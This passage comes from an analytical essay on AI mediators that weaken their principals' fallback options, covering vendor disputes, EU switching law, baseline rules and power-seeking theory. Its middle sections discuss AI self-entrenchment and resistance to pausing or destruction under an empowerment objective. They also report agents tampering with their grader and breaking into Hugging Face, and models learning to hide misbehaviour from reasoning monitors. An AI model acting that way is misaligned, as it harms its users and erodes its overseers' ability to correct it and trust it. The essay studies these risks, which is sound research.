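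OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced an agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

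The reversal fits OpenAI's stated reason, since OpenAI got the protections it had said were missing. It would also fit a bargaining strategy, because announcing a cutoff lowers what the other side can expect without a new deal, so it may agree to worse terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays other guesses from the news site TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, but nothing has confirmed them. Settling the matter would require the price before and after the dispute, and OpenAI's own estimate of how many programmers would have moved to its tools.

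Anthropic had acted similarly a year earlier, in June 2025, when it restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. AI Central attributes the decision to Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems. Such a rule could benefit Anthropic by protecting its research even if no programmer switched tools. But because Anthropic acted on reports of a purchase, a tool's users can lose access to Claude before a rival owns the tool.

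### Meta and rival chatbots in WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant from offering it on the app. Companies already doing so had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Businesses such as shops and airlines could still use AI to answer their customers, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

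Meta justified the terms by saying that it had built the business interface for companies that serve their customers, and that chatbots put a heavy load on it. Competition authorities suspected that Meta was using WhatsApp's popularity to favour its own assistant. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to impose similar interim measures. Meta objected that people can easily reach other assistants through app stores and websites.

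If chatbots cost Meta more than they brought in, removing them would have saved it money even if every user had opened the same assistant elsewhere. But Meta could have charged their providers for the load instead. In March 2026 it offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for a year for a fee, which suggests that charging was practical all along. A company concerned only about costs would normally charge a fee that covers them rather than ban the chatbots.

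A fee set well above cost can also weaken alternatives, since a rival must then raise its prices or lose money on each conversation. The decisive facts are what a chatbot's messages cost Meta and how many people started using Meta AI because their usual assistant was no longer available, but neither figure is public.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Data Act is meant to make it easier to leave a provider. Since 12 September 2025 it has applied to cloud computing and to much of the software that companies use over the internet, which would probably include the system that schedules the dairy's deliveries. A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve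 its data.

Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all. Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early remain legal, so providers could rely more on those to keep customers.

The dairy could take with it the data it entered and the data its use of the system generated, but it has no right to the provider's trade secrets, which may include the rules that produced its schedules. It would know where each lorry went each day for two years, but it might not know why.

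The Digital Markets Act covers only the large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. The first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere for free and must not obstruct switching between apps. WhatsApp must also let other messaging services connect to it on request. That rule concerns messages between people, so it doesn't clearly entitle an AI assistant to operate in the app. In the Meta case, the Commission relied on general competition law instead.

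Neither act stops a provider from ending the relationship. Constantin observes that Europe's cloud rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. Cursor's protection came from its contract's notice period, which gave it about two and a half months.

The value of switching rights depends on what the customer would have to replace. In its 2025 investigation of cloud services, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, and that technical barriers and charges for moving data were obstacles to switching. Some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied. Changing the AI model inside a tool can be much easier. A Cursor user who lost access to OpenAI's models could have selected another company's model in the same window, but a firm that has rewritten its procedures around one system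 has far more to redo.

When the dairy dismissed its planners, its fallback fell from 40,000 euros a month to 25,000. Suppose that missing records account for 4,000 of the lost 15,000. Exporting those records perfectly would then raise the fallback to 29,000. It would not recover the other 11,000, which was lost because the planners now work elsewhere and the managers are out of practice at planning. If the dairy needs six months to hire and train replacements, a right to switch within three months helps it only if a rival provider is ready to take over.

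## Self-entrenchment and power-seeking by the AI system

The planters, OpenAI and Meta all made deliberate decisions about other people's alternatives. An AI mediator could weaken its principals' fallbacks without anyone at its provider deciding that it should, if four conditions hold:

1. The mediator's objective rises when principals keep using it, or when it can choose outcomes that the participation constraint now forbids.
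2. Its actions affect the principals' fallbacks.
3. Planning or training can find the actions that lower those fallbacks.
4. Nothing penalises such actions enough to outweigh the gain.

A mediator that meets the first two conditions has an incentive to weaken its principals' fallbacks, but all four are needed to predict that it will. A scheduling system might gain from the dairy's dependence and never discover this, or it might discover it and hold back because its developers trained it to keep customers able to manage alone.

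### Better terms and longer use

The mediator must give the principal at least its fallback, so a weaker fallback lets the mediator choose outcomes that give the principal less. The shadow price of this constraint measures the mediator's gain, which is zero when the principal gets more than its fallback. But a weaker fallback also makes the principal less likely to replace the mediator, and this can matter even when the principal gets far more than its fallback in a typical year.

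Suppose the mediator's terms never change, but its value to the dairy varies from year to year and is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 50. The dairy cancels after the first year in which this value is lower than that of its fallback. With a fallback of 35, it has a 25% chance of cancelling each year, so the contract lasts four years on average. If the fallback drops to 32, the chance is 10% and the contract lasts ten years on average. The drop doesn't change what the dairy pays each year or the average value of 40 a year it gets until it cancels, but a mediator whose objective adds up over years of use gains an average of six more years.

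*Self-entrenchment* is conduct that makes a system harder to remove or replace, and a system can do this by degrading a fallback. A rule that froze the dairy's terms would stop the mediator from giving the dairy less, but the mediator would still gain from a longer contract. If the provider were going to retire the system on a fixed date whatever customers did, the mediator could gain from giving the dairy less but not from trying to extend its contract.

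### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, the variables the decision might affect and the agent's utility, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves that an agent can benefit from a change to a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the agent's utility. The agent's decision must also be able to change the variable, which, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out, requires a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable.

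Everitt and colleagues call the resulting incentive an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains it by asking whether the choice would matter to the agent if it could choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects.

For a mediator whose baseline is the present fallback, two chains run through the fallback:

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{fallback} \rightarrow \text{baseline} \rightarrow \text{permitted outcomes} \rightarrow \text{objective}$$

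$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{fallback} \rightarrow \text{chance of replacement} \rightarrow \text{objective}$$

A different baseline could break the upper chain, as the next section discusses, but the lower one would remain.

The earlier test for degradation checks for almost the same thing. In the export-tool example, the effect through the fallback is the 10 that the provider gained by trapping customers.

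A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. The upper chain exists even when the constraint is slack.

The arrows also have to match the real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives two diagrams that imply exactly the same observations, only one of which identifies the incentive correctly. Suppose that whenever a mediator switches to a file format that other software can't read, the customer's fallback gets worse and the contract lasts longer. One diagram might have arrows from the switch to both results, while another has an arrow from the switch to the fallback and one from the fallback to contract length. Both fit the records, but only the second shows that the mediator gains by worsening the fallback. One could test which is right by giving some customers a converter for the new format and seeing whether they leave sooner.

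According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility. So if a correct causal diagram has no path from a principal's fallback to the mediator's objective, the mediator can't be lowering the fallback on purpose. A path doesn't establish intent, however, because the mediator might be lowering the fallback only as a side effect of scheduling well.

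### The general case for power-seeking

The best-known argument that AI systems will resist replacement comes from Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may have incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This argument doesn't involve participation constraints.

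Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make this precise in 2021, in work that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. It gets a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$ and multiplies future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step it has to wait. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most it can collect starting from $s$. The agent's power in that state is

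$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where the average covers all the reward functions that the agent might turn out to have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite for very patient agents.

For example, suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any of $n$ states and must then stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the state with the highest reward. Its power is the average of that highest reward, $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

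Turner and colleagues prove that keeping more options open tends to be optimal for most ways of rearranging rewards among states. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Shutting down is best in the two where the shutdown state has the reward of 3, and entering the room is best in the other four.

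A mediator that loses a customer can no longer affect that customer's affairs, so the loss is like a partial shutdown. The general theory therefore suggests that most goals would give a mediator some reason to entrench itself. The four-condition argument is narrower because it applies only to a mediator whose own objective is better served by continued use or looser constraints.

### Do the objections reach the narrower argument?

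Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. For example, he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Arguments for existential risk need the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

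The narrower argument doesn't need that stronger claim, since a mediator that costs the dairy 20 a year harms it without threatening anyone else. But the bank example does apply. A mediator could have a clear incentive to weaken a fallback but also values that stop it from doing so, which is why the fourth condition is necessary.

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are very different from taking resources from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the connection. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. The narrower argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the fallback is already part of the mediator's constraint. But Gallow's point suggests a limit, since a mediator may gain from a dairy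 that can't afford to leave but not from one that goes bankrupt.

Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but we learn little from that about how likely he was to end up a robber. An agent acts on the values it has, and training makes some values much more likely than others. This is a serious problem for using the theorem to make predictions, but it doesn't affect the narrower argument, which starts from the objective that developers actually gave the mediator.

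His remaining objection is that a real threat should survive easy fixes. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would choose Dreamland, which would solve the problem. If a clever agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as equivalent to being shut down, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

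Adding harmless states, as Dreamland does, wouldn't help the dairy, because it doesn't change what a mediator gains from a longer contract. It is unclear whether the narrower incentive would survive a feasible fix, but a better baseline might remove part of it.

Thorstad is also sceptical that training will produce badly misaligned systems. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer to a direct question is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. The case shows that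 current systems can find harmful methods that nobody asked for, although these agents weren't weakening anyone's fallback.

Penalties can also fail. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. If a developer penalises a mediator only for degradation that auditors can see, the mediator might also learn to hide it.

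### How current assistants treat dependence

Most of the evidence on how models treat dependence comes from chatbots that serve one person at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, didn't have to read them. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

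The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, or that the person was handing over moral judgments or important personal decisions. The most common severe form, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. It was also more common among people who seemed to rely heavily on the AI.

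Sharma and colleagues do not treat every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go. But their fallback is worse, so a GPS provider could charge them more. The study therefore doesn't directly measure dependence in the sense used here.

Its findings on user feedback are more relevant. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and can supply the reward when developers train a chatbot. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated a more disempowering answer above a less disempowering one.

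Training on approval could therefore reward an assistant for making people rely on it, even if nobody wants that. This would meet the first and third conditions without any planning by the model. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a genuine wish to defer. They found that the share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell whether the models changed or different users started leaving feedback.

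Benchmarks test more directly whether assistants help people stay independent. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures six behaviours, including encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and maintaining social boundaries. It found low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Scores varied widely between developers and did not consistently improve with capability, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

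In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the assistant showed a particular helpful or harmful behaviour. Both were also among the ten tested.

| Topic | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
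|---|---|---|
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| All topics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

In one scenario, models analysed and interpreted the data for a university student's psychology paper instead of helping the student learn to do it. In another, a user was choosing between two jobs and the assistant began with a recommendation. Models showed more dependence-building behaviour with simulated teenagers than with adults.

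These rates probably overstate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were told to push the assistant towards a failure and to change tactics if it resisted. Reviewers found significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they checked. In a separate review, a majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases.

Neither the benchmarks nor the Claude study shows that a model acts in order to keep its users. A model might give a student finished work because the student asked for it, or because doing so makes the student dependent. To separate these explanations, researchers could make identical requests but tell the model in half the runs that it will be replaced once the user can manage alone. If it taught less in those runs, that would be evidence that it was responding to the gain from dependence. None of these three studies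 varied that gain.

### Erosion that nobody plans

Systems that are hard to leave can take over a market even if neither the systems nor their developers aim for this. Suppose two scheduling systems start with 1,000 customers each and gain no new ones. One loses 25% of its customers each year, and the other loses only 10% because its customers have weaker fallbacks. After ten years they have about 56 and 349 customers. If developers then copy the more successful design, they will also copy whatever made it hard to leave. Competition will then have selected for the fallback-lowering behaviour that the third condition requires.

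*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work. Pay for labour is about 60% of US GDP. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have much less reason to do so.

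This can happen even if no company wants it. Each one replaces workers because its competitors will do so if it doesn't, and the companies that profit can use their money to influence policy in their favour. People may also stop learning skills before AI can replace those skills. A student who expects AI to take over route planning will train for something else, so the dairy could struggle to hire a planner while it still needs one.

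By the earlier test, most of this isn't degradation, since a company that replaces workers to save money would do so even if the workers' other options stayed the same. People could also remain wealthy through shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that people would still lose influence over what the economy produces. They describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how likely the whole chain is to occur.

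Lo and Zhao ask when competition would instead favour AI systems that help people. In their model, systems that share software and infrastructure form a lineage and can fail together. Helping people takes resources that a system could use to copy itself, but people may restore the helpful systems after a failure.

A simplified version shows how this works. In a normal generation, each helpful system leaves 2 copies and each selfish system leaves 3. In one generation out of four there is a shared failure, after which people restore every helpful system and no selfish ones. If a share $f$ of the lineage is helpful, its long-run growth rate is

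$$0.75\ln(3-f) + 0.25\ln f,$$

which is highest when $f = 0.75$. Now suppose half the selfish systems can restore themselves after a failure. The last term becomes $0.25\ln(0.5 + 0.5f)$, and growth is highest when no systems are helpful. People still restore every helpful system, but the lineage no longer needs them enough to make helping worthwhile.

People are safer when AI systems do badly without them, so the systems' own fallback matters here. Lo and Zhao find that poor judgment about which systems deserve restoring weakens this protection too. People may also leave the judging to others, since everyone benefits from helpful systems whether or not they helped judge them.

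### Objectives that count human power

Developers could change the mediator's objective so that it counts what people lose when their options get worse. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a system that tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. It doesn't need to know their actual goals. They measure the power of person $h$ in bits:

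$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,2},$$

where $C_{h,g}$ is roughly the probability that the person achieves goal $g$ if they try, with a discount for delay. Someone who can certainly achieve any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Someone with only a 50% chance at each has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

The system then combines everyone's power as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

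where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$ and two people who have 1 bit each, $P$ is 0. If one of them loses that bit, $P$ is negative however much the other gains. The mediator that maximised total benefit, by contrast, would accept any loss to A if B gained more.

However, $I_h$ includes what people can do with the system's help, so the system may try to protect itself for their sake. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case where one person has $y$ bits of power while the system runs and only $x$ when it doesn't. The system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Under most conditions it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to stop it or relies on it too much. When $x$ and $y$ are large, it prefers a working pause button to none if approximately

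$$p\,\gamma\,(y-x) < 1,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person pauses it at each step and $\gamma$ is its discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 10 bits, it tolerates a chance of up to about 10%. With a gap of 20 bits, it tolerates only 5%. Dependence therefore leads to self-entrenchment even though the objective gives no value to the system's own survival. And once both buttons are off, $x$ no longer affects the objective, so the system has no reason to maintain the person's fallback.

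Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might stop working at any step. Suppose it can do all the dairy's planning, which gives the managers 10 bits of power while it runs and 2 if it fails, or it can teach them as it goes, which gives them 9 and 7. A system that never expected to fail would do all the planning. If it averaged the bits, it would teach only if the chance of failure were above 17%. But the proposed objective is risk-averse, so with its risk and inequality settings at 1 and only one period to consider, the system would teach if the chance were above 0.4%.

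The provider that faced a 10% chance of an outage had a similar reason to keep A's planners in practice. Here the designers can choose the failure rate the system assumes, and can set it higher than the real one. Setting it far too high would presumably make the system hold back useful help. Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the system assume that it might become corrupted and start minimising human power, which should give it a reason to keep people able to manage even if it opposes them.

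The objective also favours binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what the system will do. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) built this in by assuming that people prepare for the worst action the system hasn't ruled out. A mediator with such an objective might, for example, promise to keep its export tool, while a provider interested only in fees would rather stay free to remove it.

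Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several side effects. The system might mislead people about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. And it might still refuse to be paused or destroyed. They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increases human power by its own measure. That offers little reassurance if the measure or the system's model of the world is wrong. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of the whole approach, which they have so far analysed only in small theoretical examples.

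They also describe a more modest use of the measure, as a limit on a system that otherwise serves its current principal. The system could take an action only if it expected long-term human power to stay at or above its present level. This would rule out many ways of degrading a fallback. But if people lost power for some other reason, the present level would drop and the limit would loosen. A participation constraint whose baseline is the present fallback loosens in the same way when that fallback gets worse.

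## Which baseline rules remove the incentive

A baseline removes the incentive for degradation if nothing that the mediator or the provider does can change it.

Write $b_A(a,\omega)$ for A's baseline, where $a$ stands for everything the mediator and provider do and $\omega$ for everything else that happens. The criterion, which we can call *invariance*, is

$$b_A(a,\omega) = b_A(a',\omega) \quad \text{for all } a,\, a' \text{ and } \omega.$$

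An invariant baseline can still change over time. The dairy's baseline could follow milk prices or drivers' wages, for example, as long as the provider can't influence them. Degrading the dairy's alternatives then costs the provider money without loosening the constraint. Degradation doesn't loosen the constraint for a mediator that maximises total benefit either. If A's baseline is fixed at 30, a plan that gives A 25 stays forbidden however weak A's fallback becomes.

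In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's labour model, the employer's guns can't change the worker's "intrinsic" outside option, $\bar{u}$, so $\bar{u}$ would be an invariant baseline. If a court could make the employer give every worker at least $\bar{u}$, guns would only add expense, and the employer would buy none.

But a principal that is free to leave will go whenever leaving is worth more than the baseline, so the provider must give A at least

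$$\max(b_A,\, d_A),$$

where $d_A$ is A's present fallback. An invariant baseline therefore stops the provider from gaining by pushing the fallback below $b_A$, but the provider can still gain by keeping it from rising above $b_A$.

Even a perfect baseline protects only the minimum A gets. A weaker fallback still makes A less likely to leave, and it can also reduce A's share of the surplus if the rule for sharing gains depends on the fallback, as described in the next section.

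### Five rules and two temptations

In the original example, sharing the mediator is worth 100, A and B each have a fallback of 30, and the provider takes the rest as its fee. Suppose the provider could spend 10 to lower A's fallback to 10, for instance by buying a freight broker and closing it.

In a separate case, a new scheduling service is about to open, which would raise A's fallback to 40. The provider could stop it at a cost of 4, perhaps by signing an exclusive deal for the road data the service needs.

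Five rules could set A's baseline:

- *Present fallback*: what A could get today by leaving.
- *Frozen*: what A could have got on the day it signed.
- *Higher-of*: the frozen baseline or the present fallback, whichever is higher.
- *No-AI estimate*: an estimate of what A would have today if the AI mediator had never existed.
- *Added-back losses*: the present fallback plus whatever the mediator or provider has taken from it.

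The provider's profit for one year would be:

| Rule | Leave A's fallback at 30 | Lower it to 10 | Let the improvement happen | Block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present fallback | 40 | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| Frozen, A bound to stay | 40 | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| Frozen, A free to leave | 40 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Higher-of | 40 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| No-AI estimate | 40 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Added-back losses, ignoring blocked gains | 40 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
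| Added-back losses, counting blocked gains | 40 | 30 | 30 | 26 |

If the baseline is A's present fallback, the provider profits both from lowering A's fallback and from blocking an improvement to it. Under every other rule, lowering the fallback is unprofitable, because the provider would spend 10 and still owe A 30. Those rules differ mainly in how they treat the blocked improvement.

### Freezing the baseline

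A frozen baseline stays at 30 when the new service opens. If A is free to leave, the provider must match the 40 A could get elsewhere, so the provider's fee drops to 30. If the provider spends 4 to block the service, its fee stays at 40 and its profit is 36. The frozen rule then gives the same results as the higher-of rule, because being free to leave already guarantees A the higher of the two amounts.

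Binding A to stay would remove the incentive to block. The provider would collect 40 whether or not the new service opened, so it would have no reason to spend 4. However, A would then be stuck with 30 while firms that hadn't signed could get 40.

The higher-of rule has another gap. Once the new service has raised A's fallback to 40, the provider can still gain by pushing it back to 30, which costs 2.5 under the earlier formula, $g^2/40$, and raises the fee by 10. A stricter rule could set the baseline at the highest level A's fallback has ever reached, so that no later reduction would be profitable. But this would make blocking the new service far more attractive. If the service would last only a year, letting it open would cost the provider 10 once under the higher-of rule, but 10 every year from then on under the stricter rule, which is worth 200 today at 5% interest.

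Critch's shared machine works much like a frozen baseline. The two parties choose its whole policy before it starts. After that, the priority it gives each party changes only with how well that party's beliefs predict what the machine observes. A party can therefore lose priority because its predictions were wrong, but weakening its fallback after the start wouldn't change the policy.

Freezing also makes the date of entry matter a lot. A provider that lowers A's fallback to 10 the month before A signs gets a baseline of 10. If the fallback stays there, the provider collects 60 a year instead of 40. Over a five-year contract, it collects 100 more after spending 10 to lower the fallback. If renewal counts as a new entry, it creates the same opportunity, because A may have become dependent by then.

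The contract could set the baseline at an earlier date, before the provider started selling in A's region. An older figure is harder to manipulate but less likely to reflect A's present business. A also has an incentive to manipulate the baseline. If A spends 15 on temporary planners to raise its fallback by 5 on the baseline date, it gets 5 more in each of the next five years, a total of 25.

A frozen baseline can also become impossible to meet. Suppose that demand for milk collapses, so that sharing the mediator is worth 50 and each principal's fallback drops to 15. Mediation still creates a surplus of 20, but A and B are owed 30 each, so the provider would have to contribute 10 a year to keep the service running. If it closes the service, A and B get 15 each, although all three could have done better by continuing.

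The higher-of rule fails in the same way. Tying the baseline to an outside index would help. If the contract adjusted the 30 in proportion to a regional milk price, and that price halved, each principal's baseline would be 15 and the service could continue. The provider's decisions still wouldn't affect the baseline unless the provider were large enough to move the index.

### Estimating what A would have had

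The no-AI estimate adjusts to such shocks without a special clause, because the collapse in demand would have hurt A even without the mediator. It also includes an improvement that the provider blocked. A's baseline is 40 whether or not the new service opens, so the provider makes 30 by doing nothing and 26 by blocking the service. If the provider instead lowered A's fallback to 10 while the improvement was due, it would make 20.

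This rule also covers dependence on the mediator. The dairy's fallback is now 25,000 euros a month, but the dairy would presumably have kept its planners without the mediator, so its baseline would still be about 40,000 if nothing else had changed.

The provider can't change what A would have had without the mediator, but nobody can observe that amount, so the contract has to use somebody's estimate. Each unit cut from the estimate adds one unit to the fee. If the provider can spend 3 to lower the estimate from 40 to 30, its fee rises from 30 to 40, and it makes 37 after the expense instead of 30.

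The provider might not need to falsify anything to do this. It holds most of the dairy's records and could favour whichever reasonable method gives a low estimate. The dairy would gain by claiming that its old planners would have become excellent.

An independent estimator could estimate the baseline from firms that never joined. If dairies that kept their own planners now clear 10% more than when this dairy signed, its baseline would rise from 40,000 to 44,000 euros. But the provider can affect those firms too. If it closes a freight broker they also use, they clear less, and the dairy's estimated baseline drops. The estimator would then need firms in places where the provider doesn't operate, which become scarcer as the mediator spreads.

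The comparison may eventually stop making sense. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes John Rawls's refusal to estimate how much better off people are than if they had never belonged to society. One scheduling system is a much smaller change than society as a whole, and a rough estimate for the dairy seems feasible two years after signing. But after AI systems had planned most of the region's freight for twenty years, there might be no sensible way to estimate what the dairy would have cleared without them.

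### Adding losses back

Adding losses back requires knowing only how much the mediator and provider reduced A's fallback. If they cut it from 30 to 10, the contract adds 20 and the baseline is 30 again. If an unrelated bankruptcy then takes away another 5, the baseline drops to 25, and the provider doesn't have to make up that loss.

This rule stops the provider from blocking the new service only if a missed increase in A's fallback counts as a loss. Blocking leaves the fallback at 30, where it was before. If only a drop counts, there is nothing to add back, and blocking yields 36, compared with 30 for not blocking. If the missed increase counts too, the baseline is 40 and blocking yields only 26.

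Dependence raises a similar question. If the contract adds back only the 4,000 euros a month that the dairy lost through missing records, the baseline is 29,000 euros. If it treats the dismissals as an effect of the mediator, the baseline is 40,000 euros. The provider would object that the dairy chose to dismiss its staff and saved their wages.

If the contract counts every blocked gain and every side effect, this rule gives the same baseline as the no-AI estimate, unless the mediator has improved A's fallback. It also needs the same information. The rule is more practical when it counts only identifiable acts, such as closing a broker, but if the list is narrow, the mediator can still worsen A's fallback through acts that aren't on it.

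A must also be able to prove what the provider did. Suppose A can prove only a share $s$ of any loss. Lowering the fallback by $g$ then raises the fee by $(1-s)g$, so the provider makes

$$40 + (1-s)g - \frac{g^2}{40}$$

and chooses $g = 20(1-s)$. If A can prove half its losses, the provider lowers the fallback by 10 and gains 2.5. It gains nothing from degradation only if A can prove everything. The contract could compensate by counting each proven loss twice, but that works only if A really can prove about half.

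### What it takes to enforce a baseline

Suppose the contract promises A 30 a year, and A's real fallback has dropped to 10. If the provider breaks the promise and offers 10, A has no better option than to accept. The provider then gains 20 a year, which at a 5% interest rate is worth $20/0.05 = 400$ today if it continues indefinitely.

The provider could post a bond, which it loses if it breaks the promise. Either the bond or the penalty that a court or regulator can impose has to be at least 400. A bond of only 300 would bring back the incentive that the frozen baseline was supposed to remove, because the provider could spend 10 to lower A's fallback, break the promise, forfeit the bond and still come out 90 ahead.

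The penalty has to be larger still if the provider might break its promise without being caught. If an enforcer catches 80% of broken promises, the penalty has to be 500. A shorter contract needs a smaller penalty, because breaking the promise with five years left is worth about 87. But when those five years end, A has to negotiate again with a fallback of 10.

A bond of 400 is ten times the 40 that the provider earns each year from this pair of principals. Few companies could set aside ten years of revenue from all their customers, so most would have to rely on outside enforcers.

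Protecting the real fallback makes the promise easier to enforce. If A could still get 25 elsewhere, the provider would gain only 5 a year by breaking the promise, and a penalty of 100 would be enough to deter it. Laws that make switching easier can therefore also help customers who stay with the provider.

The penalty also has to apply when the provider ends the service. Otherwise the provider could keep its promise and still threaten to close the service unless A agrees to a new contract with a lower baseline.

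The economist James Buchanan examined a similar problem in social contracts. In an example from his chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, two people who fight over goods end up with 10 and 2 units. They agree to disarm, which saves effort and leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, the richer person comes to think renewed fighting would leave them with 6 each. Buchanan suggests that the richer person may then accept a change to 13 and 9, to make the other less likely to break the agreement. If they signed a new contract today, starting from 6 each and sharing the gains from peace equally, they would get 11 each, so the 13 and 9 split is halfway between the old contract and the new one.

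In that example the weaker party has become stronger. When a customer becomes dependent, the provider becomes stronger instead, and A may agree to less than 30 to keep the provider from ending the service.

An outside enforcer helps, though Buchanan doubts the help will last. In a three-person version, the rich person has nothing to fear as long as he trusts the enforcer to protect the original shares. But as those shares move further from what people could get by fighting, the enforcer may become reluctant to punish violations. A regulator could similarly lose interest in defending a baseline that customers can no longer come close to matching on their own.

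### Buchanan and Gauthier on where bargaining starts

Buchanan (1975) thought that bargaining has to start from whatever balance of power exists. "We start from here, from where we are," he writes in *The Limits of Liberty*. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines people without laws who divide their effort between producing goods, guarding them and taking them from others. They eventually reach a point where nobody gains by dividing their effort differently. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", and argues that people have no basis for a contract before they reach it.

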